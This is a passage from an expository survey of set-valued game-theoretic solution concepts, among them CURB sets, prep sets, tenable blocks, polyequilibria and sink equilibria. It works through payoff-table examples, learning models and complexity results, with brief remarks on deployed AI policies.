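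A game that Bernheim credits to Mark Machina shows how much smaller a minimal CURB set can be than the set of rationalizable strategies. Two players each name a positive integer. The player with the lower number wins 1 from the other, and both get 0 if they tie. Every integer is rationalizable, since 50 is a best response to 51, 51 to 52, and so on. But 1 is a best response to every number, so every CURB set contains it for both players. Both players naming 1 is also a strict equilibrium, so it forms a CURB set by itself and is the only minimal one.

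John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already used closure under best responses in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. They called a product set with this property a formation, and a primitive formation if it contained no smaller one. They wanted to recommend one equilibrium for each game, so they started with one candidate from each primitive formation and then compared the candidates by payoff and risk. Basu and Weibull instead keep the whole set as the answer and do not choose between sets.

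Harsanyi and Selten also looked for formations in a perturbed game, where every strategy is played with at least a small probability. This can make a formation smaller than the corresponding CURB set. If Z is removed from the previous section's game, leaving rows X and Y, the minimal CURB set contains both e and f, since they earn the column player the same against X. In the perturbed game, the row player might play Y by mistake, which again rules out f, so the formation contains only (X,e).

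### The three-policy game and the tie game

We can find the smallest CURB set that contains a given policy by adding every best response to every belief over the policies included so far, until there are no new ones to add. In the three-policy game, starting from A adds b, then B, then a. The process stops there because A or B earns at least 1 against any mix of a and b, while C earns −1. The same holds for the column player, so {A,B} × {a,b} is a CURB set. It is minimal because starting from any of its four policies adds the other three.

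Starting from C and repeatedly adding best responses brings in only c, so {C} × {c} is the other minimal CURB set. Any larger CURB set must contain both minimal sets, so it must be the whole game. Of the 49 product sets in this game, three are CURB and two of those are minimal.

The even mix over A, B, a and b lies in the first block, and the strict equilibrium (C,c) is the second. The remaining Nash equilibrium, with probabilities (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), uses all three of each player's policies, so it lies in neither. These CURB sets exclude the equilibrium that passed every tremble and payoff test in the previous section. Persistent retracts gave the same division, which reflects a general result. *Strongly rational sets for normal-form games* (Grandjean, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2009) cites a proof by Mark Voorneveld that persistent retracts and minimal CURB sets coincide in generic games.

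The margin is 2 for both blocks, so measurement errors smaller than 1 in each payoff would leave them closed. The margin also means that a player who settles for a policy earning almost 2 less than the best one would still choose from inside the block.

The two concepts give different results in the tie game, which is not generic. The row player is always indifferent between T and B, so every CURB set contains both, and therefore also their best responses, L and R. The only CURB set is the whole game, whereas almost every persistent retract is a single profile.

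### Players who are only fairly sure

The closure condition covers players who are certain that the others will stay inside the set. Asheim, Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *Epistemically Robust Strategy Subsets*, show that players can have some doubt. They describe each player by a type, which is a belief about the other players' strategies and types, and they assume that the model includes every possible belief. A product set X is epistemically robust if there is a level p̄ below 1 such that, for every p from p̄ to 1, we can find a set of types Yᵢ for each player that meets two conditions:

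- Xᵢ consists of exactly the best responses of the types in Yᵢ.
- Yᵢ includes every type that believes, with probability at least p, that the others have types in their own sets and play best responses.

A strict equilibrium passes, because each player's part remains its only best response as long as it is sure enough that the others will play theirs. A pure equilibrium that is not strict always fails. At (T,L) in the tie game, for example, the column player may be certain that the row player is rational and expects L, but a rational row player who expects L could equally choose B. A column player who thinks B likely enough will choose R.

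Asheim and colleagues prove that every epistemically robust set is CURB, and that the minimal CURB sets are the same as the minimal epistemically robust sets. Not every CURB set is robust, since a non-minimal one may include policies that are never best responses. Every CURB set also contains at least one of the strategically stable sets discussed in the previous section, under both Kohlberg and Mertens' definition and Mertens' later one.

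This game from the same paper shows why the players' possible beliefs matter:

| | r | l | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 6, 4 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| u | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| m | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |

In one equilibrium, the row player plays u with probability 2/3 and m with probability 1/3, and the column player plays l with probability 1/4 and c with probability 3/4. This equilibrium is both perfect and proper. But the column player is indifferent between l and c, so the row player has no particular reason to expect probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. If the row player thinks l and c are equally likely, it expects a payoff of 2 from u, 1 from m and 2.5 from d, so it plays d. A column player who foresees this plays r. The smallest CURB set containing the mixed equilibrium is therefore the whole game, and the only minimal CURB set is the strict equilibrium (d,r).

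The block of policies A, B, a and b in the three-policy game looks similar, but no belief over a and b makes C worthwhile. As with persistent retracts, the row player stays in the block as long as it assigns probability above 1/2 to the column player doing the same. By the calculation in the first section, the row player keeps to the strict equilibrium (C,c) only if it assigns probability above 3/5 to c. The strict equilibrium therefore requires more confidence than the block, even though best responses cycle within the block.

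Olivier Tercieux made this confidence level part of the definition in 2006. As Duggan and Le Breton describe it, a p-best response set contains all the best responses to any belief that assigns a probability of at least p to the other players' sets. In the three-policy game, both blocks qualify if p is above 3/5. If p is above 1/2 but no higher than 3/5, only {A,B} × {a,b} qualifies, and if p is 1/2 or below, only the whole game does. Tercieux proved that a two-player game has exactly one minimal p-best response set when p is at most 1/2.

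This justification seems well suited to deployed systems, since an analyst rarely knows what one system's owner expects of another. It only requires each owner to be sufficiently confident that the others will stay inside the set. However, Asheim and colleagues analyse a game that is played once, after the players have thought about each other. Their result explains why players who expect each other to stay in the set would do so, but not how they came to expect that set rather than another.

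### Deviations by groups

CURB sets only consider players who change policy alone. If players can make agreements, several of them may leave together. Robert Aumann had defined a strong Nash equilibrium in 1959 as one from which no group can deviate to the benefit of all its members, but many games have none. Grandjean and colleagues therefore define a set-valued version, the strong CURB set. A joint policy for a group is a coalitional best response if it meets two conditions:

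- Each member expects at least as much from it as from its own individual best response.
- No other joint policy for the group would make every member strictly better off.

A strong CURB set is a product set that contains all of every group's coalitional best responses, for all beliefs the group's members could have over the set. Members of the same group may disagree about what outsiders will do. Minimal strong CURB sets exist in every finite game, by the same argument as for ordinary CURB sets.

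Their paper includes this game, where v is some number above 0:

| | R | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | v, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| U | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

(D,R) is a strict equilibrium and so a minimal CURB set. If v is below 4, both players would gain by moving together to (U,L), and the only minimal strong CURB set is {U,M} × {L,C}. The column player would not agree to go back, because it expects at least 3 inside that block and would get only 1 at (D,R). If v is above 4, the row player would not agree to leave (D,R), and both sets are minimal strong CURB sets.

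Grandjean and colleagues also use a three-player game by Attila Ambrus to compare strong CURB sets with coalition-proof equilibrium, which only has to withstand group deviations that no subgroup would then abandon. The game's only coalition-proof equilibrium gives every player −8. This equilibrium is strict, so it is also a minimal CURB set. The only minimal strong CURB set is a block of eight other profiles, none of which gives any player less than 0.

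Under this definition, {C} × {c} is a strong CURB set in the three-policy game, because no other joint policy gives both players at least 1. The block {A,B} × {a,b} fails the definition because moving together to (C,c) counts as a coalitional best response. If each player thinks the other equally likely to use either policy in the block, each expects exactly 1. Moving to (C,c) also gives each exactly 1, and the definition only requires members to do at least as well. If (C,c) gave each player 0.99, the block would be a strong CURB set too, so it would be unwise to read much into its exclusion, which depends on an exact tie.

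### When the set is the whole game

The main objection to CURB sets is that they often rule out nothing. In both matching pennies and the tie game, the only CURB set is the whole game. Benisch and colleagues computed minimal CURB sets for the most commonly studied types of game and found that these sets tend to be either very small or very large. They also showed that the smallest CURB set can be arbitrarily larger than the support of the only equilibrium inside it.

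Sometimes a large set is the correct answer. In matching pennies, either side of the coin is a best response to some belief about the other player, so an analyst who predicts one side would be guessing. A large set is harder to justify when it results from a tie. Suppose we add a fourth row policy, C′, to the three-policy game. It earns the row player the same as C against everything, but gives the column player 2 for choosing a, 0 for b and 1 for c. Because C′ ties with C, it is also a best response to c, and a is the best response to C′. The smallest CURB set that contains (C,c) therefore grows to include a, then A, b and B, until it is the whole game. This leaves {A,B} × {a,b} as the only minimal CURB set.

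The row player may never use C′, since C is just as good. The closure condition still requires the set to include C′, because C′ is also a best response. Voorneveld's prep sets need only one best response to each belief, so they can leave C′ out.

A game can also have several minimal CURB sets, as the three-policy game does, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one of them. Duggan and Le Breton identify a class of games that have only one. It includes every game with a single Nash equilibrium, because each minimal CURB set must contain an equilibrium and, in two-player games, different minimal CURB sets cannot overlap. It also includes all two-player zero-sum games, where each player's strategy from one equilibrium is a best response to the opponent's strategy from any other. Any two minimal CURB sets must therefore share policies, so they are the same set.

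## What to do when best responses tie, 1993 to 2026

Adding the policy C′ to the three-policy game removed (C,c) from the list of minimal CURB sets, although the row player gains nothing by using C′. Whether this is a flaw depends on how many of the tied best responses a stable set should have to contain.

Asheim and colleagues argue for including all tied best responses because opponents cannot predict which one a rational player will pick. The argument for including only one is that a player that already has a best response to whatever it expects gains nothing from a second, and keeping fewer policies in use is simpler.

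### Prep sets

Mark Voorneveld turned the argument for one best response into a solution concept, published in 2004. Voorneveld, in *Preparation and toolkit learning*, calls a product set of pure strategies a prep set (short for "preparation") if it contains at least one best response to every belief that a player can hold over the set. For every player i and every belief α over the others' strategies in X, this means

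BRᵢ(α) ∩ Xᵢ ≠ ∅,

where BRᵢ(α) here lists only the pure best responses. A CURB set has to satisfy BRᵢ(α) ⊆ Xᵢ instead. Every finite game has a minimal prep set, for the same reason that it has a minimal CURB set. Every CURB set is also a prep set, and so is every pure Nash equilibrium, strict or not.

In the tie game, {T} × {L} and {B} × {R} are both prep sets, because the two policies in each are best responses to each other. The other two cells fail because the column player would switch. The game therefore has two minimal prep sets, at the two ends of its line of equilibria, whereas its only CURB set is the whole game. In the three-policy game with C′ added, {C} × {c} is a minimal prep set alongside {A,B} × {a,b}, as it is without C′.

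Myerson and Weibull (2012), in *Tenable strategy blocks and settled equilibria*, cite a proof by Voorneveld that minimal prep sets coincide with minimal CURB sets in generic games. So whether a set must contain one best response or all of them matters only for exceptional payoff tables, but these include any table in which two policies give their owner the same payoff by construction.

Suppose the tie in the tie game was only an estimate. A small bonus for T leaves (T,L) as the only equilibrium, so {T} × {L} becomes the only minimal CURB set and the only minimal prep set. If B gets the bonus instead, {B} × {R} takes its place under both definitions. The CURB analysis of the tied table gave the whole game, which is vague but safe because it contains the correct cell either way. The prep analysis gave two cells, one of which stops being a prep set once the row player has a reason to leave it.

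This difference holds in general. A CURB set survives small payoff changes, so it always contains a minimal CURB set of the corrected game. A prep set that relies on a tie can fail after an arbitrarily small change. However, minimal CURB sets can miss outcomes that are stable once the payoffs are corrected. If C′ really earns slightly less than C, then (C,c) is a strict equilibrium, but it lies outside {A,B} × {a,b}, the only minimal CURB set of the tied table. Prep sets do not miss such cases. If a set contains no best response to some belief in the tied game, all its strategies earn strictly less than the best response to that belief, and a small enough correction cannot make the set CURB. Any set that is CURB after such a correction was therefore already a prep set. For a table with suspicious ties, it seems best to compute both kinds of set.

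### Ties that any doubt would break

Prep sets also accept equilibria that look indefensible. In Nash's example of instability, both players pick the second strategy and earn 0, although both would earn 1 if they picked the first. Any doubt that the other player will pick the second strategy breaks the tie in this example, whereas no belief about the column player can break the tie between T and B.

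One remedy is to require a set to contain best responses even when players have some doubt that the others will stay within it. Tercieux's p-best response sets, which the previous section applied to the three-policy game, come in two versions. The version used there, which Myerson and Weibull call strict, must contain every best response to each belief that assigns the set a probability of at least p. The weak version must contain at least one best response to each such belief. Nash's bad equilibrium fails both versions for every p below 1.

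In the tie game, the strict version selects only the whole game, whatever p is. Under the weak version, {T} × {L} qualifies if p is at least 1/2, because L is then a best response to every belief that the definition covers. {B} × {R} qualifies for the same values of p. If p is below 1/2, the column player may think the other row policy more likely, so it needs both L and R, while the row player still needs only one policy. The minimal sets are then {T} × {L,R} and {B} × {L,R}. In two-player games, a block is a weak p-best response set for some p below 1 exactly when the mixtures over it form an absorbing retract in Kalai and Samet's sense.

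Doubt can be combined with the requirement to include every best response. Carlsson and Wichardt do this with robust sets. They consider only beliefs that give every strategy some probability but make any strategy inside the set far more likely than any outside it. A robust set consists of exactly the best responses to such beliefs. Nash's bad equilibrium fails, but the only robust set in the tie game is again the whole game. Some games have no robust set at all, including this one:

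| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| V | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| W | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the set is {U} × {l}. Against U, the column player is indifferent between l and r, but it prefers r if it thinks a slip to W is likelier than a slip to V. So r must join the set, and then V must too, as the best response to r. But once V is in the set, the column player must consider V far likelier than W, which makes l its only best response. Without r, V is no longer a best response either, and the set shrinks back to {U} × {l}. Because of this cycle, Carlsson and Wichardt also define quasi-robust sets, which always exist but sometimes contain strategies that no permitted belief justifies.

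### What players remember

Game theorists have studied how players would come to stay inside such a set, using models of repeated play in which players form their beliefs from recent rounds. In Peyton Young's 1993 model of adaptive play, each player samples part of a short record of past play and picks a best response to that sample. If the samples are small enough relative to the record, play in every weakly acyclic game ends in a strict equilibrium, and so in a minimal CURB set with a single profile. A game is weakly acyclic if single-player best responses can lead from every joint policy to a strict equilibrium. Neither running example is weakly acyclic. Best responses from (A,a) only go round the cycle, and the tie game has no strict equilibrium.

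Sjaak Hurkens extended the result to all finite games in 1995. In his model, players may hold any belief over the actions in their memory and choose any best response to it. If their memory is long enough, play eventually enters a minimal CURB set and stays there.

Kets and Voorneveld (2005), in *Learning to be Prepared*, changed one assumption. They cite evidence that people favour recent choices, out of habit or because those choices come to mind more easily. In each round of their model, every player does the following:

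1. It looks at the last m rounds and draws a belief that covers only the actions the others used in those rounds.
2. Among its best responses to this belief, it plays the one it used most recently.

They prove that play then settles in a minimal prep set with probability one. The memory m must be at least twice the largest number of actions any player has, and at least the total number of actions plus 1, minus the number of players. The proof therefore requires 4 rounds of memory for the tie game and 6 for the three-policy game. Hurkens' proof requires 5 and 8, although he did not claim that his bound was tight.

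Suppose the players of the tie game have played (T,L) for as long as they remember. In Hurkens' model, the row player is indifferent and eventually plays B. The column player may then believe that B is likely and play R, so play keeps returning to all four cells. In the model of Kets and Voorneveld, the row player always has two best responses, so it repeats its last action and never has a reason to change. If that action was T, then after at most four rounds the column player remembers only T and plays L from then on. If it was B, the players end at (B,R) and stay there, and the row player earns 0 instead of 1.

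The general proof has the same structure. From any starting point, there is some chance that the players draw beliefs that lead them to fill their memories with the actions of one minimal prep set. After that, each player has a best response inside the set to anything it can believe, and it has used that response more recently than any action outside the set, so the players never leave. Without the habit, a player could return to an equally good action outside the set, and this could lead the players away.

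Kets and Voorneveld show that a weaker habit also works, in which players choose freely among all the best responses they used in the last m rounds. The assumption that players have tried every action at least once is harder to relax. If they choose only among actions they have used before, play settles in a minimal prep set of the smaller game made up of those actions. For example, if the row player of the tie game has only ever used B and the column player only L, they stay at (B,L), although the column player would gain 1 by trying R.

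Occasional mistakes do little to narrow these predictions in two-player games, according to Kets and Voorneveld. In Young's model, by contrast, rare mistakes can select one strict equilibrium over another.

For AI systems, the choice between the two models probably depends on how operators replace policies. An operator that keeps its current policy until something strictly better appears behaves like the players in Kets and Voorneveld's model. An operator that retrains from scratch and deploys whichever best response training finds behaves more like Hurkens' players, and CURB sets give the safer prediction.

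### Tenable blocks

Allowing a set to contain only one best response does not help with every tie. Myerson and Weibull give an example in which two players want to choose the same colour. If both choose red or both choose blue, each gets 1, and if the row player chooses blue and the column player red, each gets 0. If the row player chooses red and the column player blue, they play matching pennies for stakes of 2:

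| | Red | Blue, heads | Blue, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, heads | 1, 1 | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| Red, tails | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| Blue | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Matching pennies is worth 0 to each player on average, so this is little more than a coordination game with two good outcomes. When both choose red, the row player's choice of heads or tails has no effect, so its two red policies tie. But if it plans to show heads, the column player gains by switching to blue and tails. The row player's best response is then red and tails, and the column player switches to blue and heads. Each colour is also the best response to an even mix of the opponent's two plans for the pennies game. The whole game is therefore the only CURB set and the only prep set.

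We could give the row player one more program, which chooses red and flips a coin in the pennies game. This program and the column player's red form a minimal prep set, because the column player can no longer exploit a predictable choice. The program only mixes policies the row player already had, so prep sets depend on a detail that arguably should not matter. The whole game is still the only CURB set.

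Tenable blocks, which Myerson and Weibull published in *Econometrica* in 2015, handle such cases by assuming more about how the players behave. A block is a product set of pure strategies, which they interpret as a convention. Their coarse version works as follows:

1. A large population stands behind each player. When someone from it plays the game, there is a probability above 1 − ε that this person considers only the strategies in the block. The others may each consider any other set of strategies.
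2. Everyone picks the best strategy among those they consider, given how the other populations actually play. The populations are therefore in a Nash equilibrium of this larger game.
3. The block is coarsely tenable if, for some ε, it contains a best response for every player in every such equilibrium, whatever the unconventional people consider.

A coarsely settled equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that uses only strategies from a minimal coarsely tenable block. The colour game has two minimal blocks. One combines the two red row policies with all three column policies, and the other combines all three row policies with the two blue column policies. In every equilibrium inside the first block, the column player chooses red and the row player shows heads with probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so the column player gains nothing by switching to blue. The players therefore agree on red in the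 first block and on blue in the second. The game also has an equilibrium in which both players mix over all their policies. This equilibrium is persistent, because the only absorbing retract is the whole game, but it is not coarsely settled.

Myerson and Weibull also define a fine version, which assumes that, among the unconventional people, those who consider a larger set of strategies are far more common than those who consider only part of that set. The test then covers fewer populations, so smaller blocks can qualify. In the colour game, the block containing the two red row policies and the column player's red qualifies. Every finely settled equilibrium is also proper in Myerson's 1978 sense. The coarse and fine versions agree in generic games, and every finite game has at least one equilibrium that is settled in both senses.

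In the tie game, the minimal tenable blocks are {T} × {L} and {B} × {R} under both versions. T is a best response for the row player whatever a few unconventional people do, and L is the column player's best response as long as nearly everyone in the row population plays T. Nash's bad equilibrium is not tenable, because a few people who consider only the first strategy are enough to make that strategy better for everyone else. In the three-policy game, the minimal tenable blocks are the same as the minimal CURB sets.

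Carlsson and Wichardt object that tenable blocks give finer predictions only because they assume some equilibrium coordination. They accept that assumption for established conventions, the case Myerson and Weibull have in mind. It is harder to accept for policies that have only just begun to interact. In the colour game, the prediction depends on the row population keeping a suitable balance of heads and tails, which a new opponent could not count on.

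### Replacements that work against everything in the set

The concepts so far all depend on what a player would do given some belief or some pattern of play. Polyequilibrium, defined in Milchtaich's *Polyequilibrium* (2019), does not use beliefs. A product set X is a polyequilibrium if every strategy outside it has a replacement inside it that earns the player at least as much against every combination of the others' strategies in X. The same replacement must work against all of these combinations. A single profile is a polyequilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.

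In the tie game, T and B can each replace the other, so the minimal polyequilibria are {T} × {L} and {B} × {R}. Milchtaich also defines a strict version, in which the replacement must give a higher payoff against every combination. Every strict polyequilibrium is a CURB set, and the only strict polyequilibrium in the tie game is the whole game.

A polyequilibrium contains at least one best response to each belief over it, so it is also a prep set, but a prep set need not be a polyequilibrium. In one of Milchtaich's examples, the row player has two risky policies and a safe one. The first risky policy earns −1 against the column player's first policy and 2 against the second, and the other risky policy earns 2 and −1. The safe policy earns 0 against both. Whatever the row player believes about these two column policies, one of the risky policies has an expected payoff of at least 1/2, so a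 CURB set can leave out the safe policy. But neither risky policy does at least as well as the safe one against both column policies, so a polyequilibrium that contains both column policies can leave out the safe policy only if it includes some other policy that does.

This test is more suitable for an operator that has to withdraw a policy before knowing which opponents it will meet. It also depends only on the order of the payoffs, which helps when scores rank outcomes reliably but the differences between scores mean little.

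Milchtaich uses the set to make predictions and does not require it to be minimal. A prediction holds in a polyequilibrium if it is true of every profile in the set. The block {A,B} × {a,b} in the three-policy game is a polyequilibrium, because C earns −1 against both a and b, while A earns at least 0 against each. We can therefore predict that the two payoffs add up to 2, although none of the four profiles is an equilibrium.

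### Near-ties

Trained agents rarely find an exact best response, and they may not notice small differences in payoff. Suppose each agent in the tie game accepts any policy whose payoff is within β of the best, and T earns the row player a bonus ε. If ε is larger than β, play settles at (T,L). If ε is at most β and β is below 1, the row player keeps using both policies, the column player follows, and all four cells recur as if the tie were exact. The bonus therefore makes {T} × {L} more stable only when agents are precise enough to respond to it.

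*Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms* (Singh and Brown, preprint, September 2026) studies whether imprecise best responses can be useful. Two agents work towards a shared objective W, scaled so that the best joint action has value 1. W never falls when an agent contributes more, but additional contributions add less and less, a property called submodularity. Each agent's payoff is the amount its participation adds to W. In each step, the algorithm picks one agent at random, and that agent chooses among all the actions within β of its best response to the other agent's current action, each with positive probability.

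Where play can end up depends only on β, whatever the exact probabilities. It always reaches a recurrent class, a group of joint actions that the agents keep revisiting and never leave. For β below 1/2, Singh and Brown prove these guarantees:

- If play stops at a single joint action, that action is a Nash equilibrium with a value above 1/2 + β.
- In a recurrent class without the optimum, every value is above 1/2 − β/2 and at least one is above 1/2 + β.
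- In a recurrent class that contains the optimum, no value is below 1/2 − 3β/2.

Earlier work had shown only that every Nash equilibrium in these games is worth at least 1/2. With β = 0.1, a single joint action where play stops is worth more than 0.6, and every recurrent joint action is worth at least 0.35.

The first guarantee follows from submodularity, which implies that at least one agent can secure a total value of 1/2 by playing its part of the optimum, whatever the other agent does. If play has stopped somewhere else, this action must be more than β worse than the agent's current one, because otherwise the agent would sometimes choose it. The current value is therefore above 1/2 + β.

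A small example shows both the benefit and the cost. The rows are one agent's actions, the columns are the other's, and the entries are values of W:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

With β = 0, agents that start at (3,3) stay there, because the value falls from 0.51 to 0.5 if either agent changes its action alone. With β = 0.1, the row agent sometimes moves to row 1 anyway, the column agent responds with column 1, and both then stay at the optimum. With β = 0.2, they also accept the drop from 1 to 0.8, and from there they can reach all nine cells.

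Singh and Brown also simulated two larger games with 50 actions per agent. In one, the agents could leave the worst equilibrium for the optimum with little loss of payoff, and with tolerances up to about 0.1 they reached only the optimum. In the other, leaving meant a large loss of payoff, and the average value started to fall as soon as β was large enough to merge the recurrent classes. They acknowledge that two games are too few to establish a pattern. Their proofs cover only two agents, and each agent has to evaluate all its actions at every step.

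The guarantees also depend on the shared objective, so they do not apply to the three-policy game, but we can still follow the same process there. An agent that leaves (C,c) lowers its payoff by 2. To leave the block {A,B} × {a,b}, an agent must choose a policy whose payoff is 3 below that of its best response, because each agent now responds to a single action of the other instead of a mixture. If β is at least 2 but below 3, the agents eventually leave (C,c), the strict equilibrium. Once in the block, they stay there and keep moving among its four profiles.

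## Sink equilibria and algorithms for finding stable sets, 2005 to 2010

When the tolerance is zero, Singh and Brown's process is a random walk along exact best responses, and its recurrent classes are sink equilibria. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced sink equilibria in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (2005) to study how much a group loses when each player keeps reacting to the others in its own interest.

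The price of anarchy, the standard measure of the loss from selfish play, divides the value of the best outcome for the group by the value of the worst Nash equilibrium. Goemans and colleagues objected that many games have no pure equilibrium and that expecting players to randomise is often unrealistic. Even if a pure equilibrium exists, players who keep reacting to each other may never reach it. Goemans and colleagues therefore replaced the equilibria in the ratio with the long-run outcomes of these reactions.

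### The preference graph

Sink equilibria are defined on a graph with one node for each pure joint policy. An arrow runs from one node to another if they differ in a single player's policy and that player earns more at the second. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) calls this the preference graph. A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. A single node is a sink equilibrium if no player can gain by changing policy there, so the one-node sinks are the pure Nash equilibria.

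Every finite game has at least one sink. If we merge each group of mutually reachable nodes into a single node, the merged graph has no cycles, so a path along its arrows must end at a group with no arrows leading out. Biggar and Papadimitriou argue that pure Nash equilibrium is largely uncontroversial and that its only recognised flaw is that some games have none. Mixed equilibria and sinks are two ways to extend it to every game.

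In the three-policy game, the cycle through (A,a), (A,b), (B,b) and (B,a) is a sink, because the only improving move at each node is the next step of the cycle. The strict equilibrium (C,c) is the other sink. At each of the remaining four nodes, both players get −1, and one player's best response leads to (C,c) while the other's leads into the cycle. If the two players are equally likely to move first, play that starts at one of these four nodes ends in each sink half the time.

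Goemans and colleagues draw arrows only for best responses, not for every improvement. At each step of their random walk, one player, chosen uniformly at random, moves. The value of a sink is the players' total payoff, averaged over a long walk inside it. The "price of sinking" is the highest possible total payoff divided by the value of the worst sink. In the three-policy game, both sinks give each player an average of 1, and no joint policy gives the two players more than 2 in total, so the price of sinking is 1.

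In the main example, best responses lead to a much larger loss relative to the optimum. Each of n agents can work and earn 1, or choose one of several antisocial strategies and compete for a single prize of 2, with nothing for the losers. Whatever the others have chosen, an agent can find an antisocial strategy that wins. The best outcome for the group has n − 1 agents working and one taking the prize, for a total of n + 1. Every Nash equilibrium is worth at least n, because each agent could secure 1 by working. But working is never a best response to the others' current strategies, so the only sink consists of the profiles in which nobody works, each worth 2. With nine agents, the optimum is 10, every Nash equilibrium is worth at least 9, and best responses lead to a total of 2.

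The mixed equilibria are good for the group because any particular antisocial strategy is unlikely to win against opponents who randomise, whereas agents who can see what the others are doing know which strategy will win. The result assumes that agents look only one move ahead, which Goemans and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many situations.

### Sinks and CURB sets

The two sinks of the three-policy game contain the same profiles as its two minimal CURB sets, but the concepts often differ. A CURB set is a product set, so it includes every combination of the policies in it, whereas a sink can be any group of nodes. The following game is a version of one that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964:

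| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −3, −3 |
| 2 | −3, −3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | −3, −3 | 1, 0 |

The only sink is a cycle through the six profiles in which one player gets 1 and the other 0. Each player uses all three policies in this cycle, so the only CURB set is the whole game, including the three profiles in which both players lose 3. Players who take turns replying to each other's current policy avoid those losses once they are in the cycle, but they may not if they choose according to what they expect the other to do next. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows that cycles with no outgoing arrows are stable under two standard learning processes, but the outcomes of learning do not always match the sinks.

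Sink equilibria also account only for deviations from pure profiles, whereas CURB sets include best responses to uncertain beliefs about the opponent. Suppose the row player in Shapley's game can also sit out and get −0.5 whatever the column player does. No arrow leads from the sink to this policy, because the row player always gets at least 0 in the sink. But if the row player believes the three columns are equally likely, each of its original policies has an expected payoff of −2/3, so sitting out is its best response. The CURB set therefore includes this policy, even though the sink does not.

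It also matters whether the arrows show all improvements or only best responses. Suppose we add a safe row policy D to the three-policy game. D earns the row player the same amount against a as against b, and the column player's payoff against D is 0 for a or b and −1 for c. If D earns the row player 0.5, it is never a best response to any belief over a and b, since either A or B has an expected payoff of at least 1 under every such belief. The minimal CURB set therefore excludes D. But the sink of the preference graph includes D, because the row player earns 0 at (A,b) and improves by switching to D. If D earns 1.5, it is the best response when a and b are equally likely, so the minimal CURB set includes it too. The sink of the best-response graph excludes D in both cases, because the best responses to a and b are A and B, which each earn 2.

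Measurement errors also affect the three concepts differently. In the original three-policy game, the best-response graph has no exit from the cycle if every payoff is accurate to within 1.5, because an exit would require a payoff of −1 to appear higher than one of 2. The CURB block remains closed if the errors are below 1. In the preference graph, errors above 0.5 could create an exit, because a player with a payoff of 0 might appear to gain by switching to a policy that actually earns −1. The preference graph uses only the order of the payoffs, so one wrong comparison can change which nodes form a sink.

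### Which way the arrows point when payoffs tie

In the tie game, the sinks depend on whether we draw arrows between profiles that give the moving player the same payoff. If arrows require a strict improvement, the row player never moves. The column player moves from (T,R) to (T,L) and from (B,L) to (B,R), so the game has two one-node sinks, (T,L) and (B,R). If ties also produce arrows, the row player can move freely between T and B. Play can then go from (T,L) through (B,L), (B,R) and (T,R) back to (T,L), so all four profiles form a single sink.

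These results match those for prep sets and CURB sets. Adding the policy C′, which ties with C for the row player, gives another example. (C,c) remains a sink if arrows mark only strict improvements, but if ties also get arrows, play can leave (C,c) through C′ and ends up in the cycle.

Papers differ on whether a player may move when it gains nothing. Goemans and colleagues let a player with several best responses choose among them arbitrarily, so it may move without gaining anything. Biggar and Papadimitriou point each arrow towards the higher payoff but allow an arrow to represent a gain of zero. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria*, define an improvement move as one that does not lower the player's payoff, but they also say that every pure Nash equilibrium is a one-node sink. That claim is false under their definition, because (T,L)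 is a pure equilibrium that the row player can leave without lowering its payoff.

The convention makes no difference in games without ties, and it can be harmless in games with them. In the three-policy game, the row player is indifferent between A and B against c, and the column player is indifferent between a and b against C, but the arrows for these ties only connect nodes outside the sinks. When two deployed policies differ only in how they affect others, however, the convention can decide whether an equilibrium counts as stable.

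### How hard it is to find a sink

Biggar and Papadimitriou note that, for a game with a complete payoff table, an algorithm can find the sinks in time almost linear in the size of the game's description. If there are no ties, we don't need to draw every arrow. For each player and each combination of the others' policies, we can sort the player's policies by payoff and link each one only to the next better one. Paths through these links reach every node that the longer arrows would. A standard graph search then finds the groups of mutually reachable nodes.

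The difficulty is the size of the table, since thirty players with two policies each have more than a billion profiles. Many such games have a much shorter description, such as a road network with a formula for the delay on each road. An efficient algorithm would have to work from that description without listing the profiles.

Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2008), in *The complexity of game dynamics*, began the study of this problem. Mirrokni and Skopalik credit them with showing that deciding whether a given profile belongs to a sink is PSPACE-hard in graphical games, where each player's payoff depends only on its neighbours in a network, and in a model of BGP, the protocol that the internet's networks use to choose routes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Lecture slides from the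 University of Illinois give the practical version of the BGP result: it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a set of route preferences can make the networks oscillate.

Mirrokni and Skopalik extended the hardness result to several other kinds of game. In weighted congestion games, players with different loads share resources such as roads. In anonymous games, only the number of players choosing each action matters. In both, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a profile belongs to a sink. It is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether the game has any sink other than its pure equilibria, in which play could cycle forever.

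Their proof for congestion games builds a game that imitates a computer with limited memory:

1. One player's strategy represents the machine's internal state, another's represents the position of its read-write head, and one further player represents each memory cell.
2. Other players act as a clock and as controls, so that every sequence of improvements carries out the machine's steps in the right order.
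3. If the machine halts, play never returns to its starting profile. Otherwise the machine eventually clears its memory and starts again, so play keeps returning to that profile.

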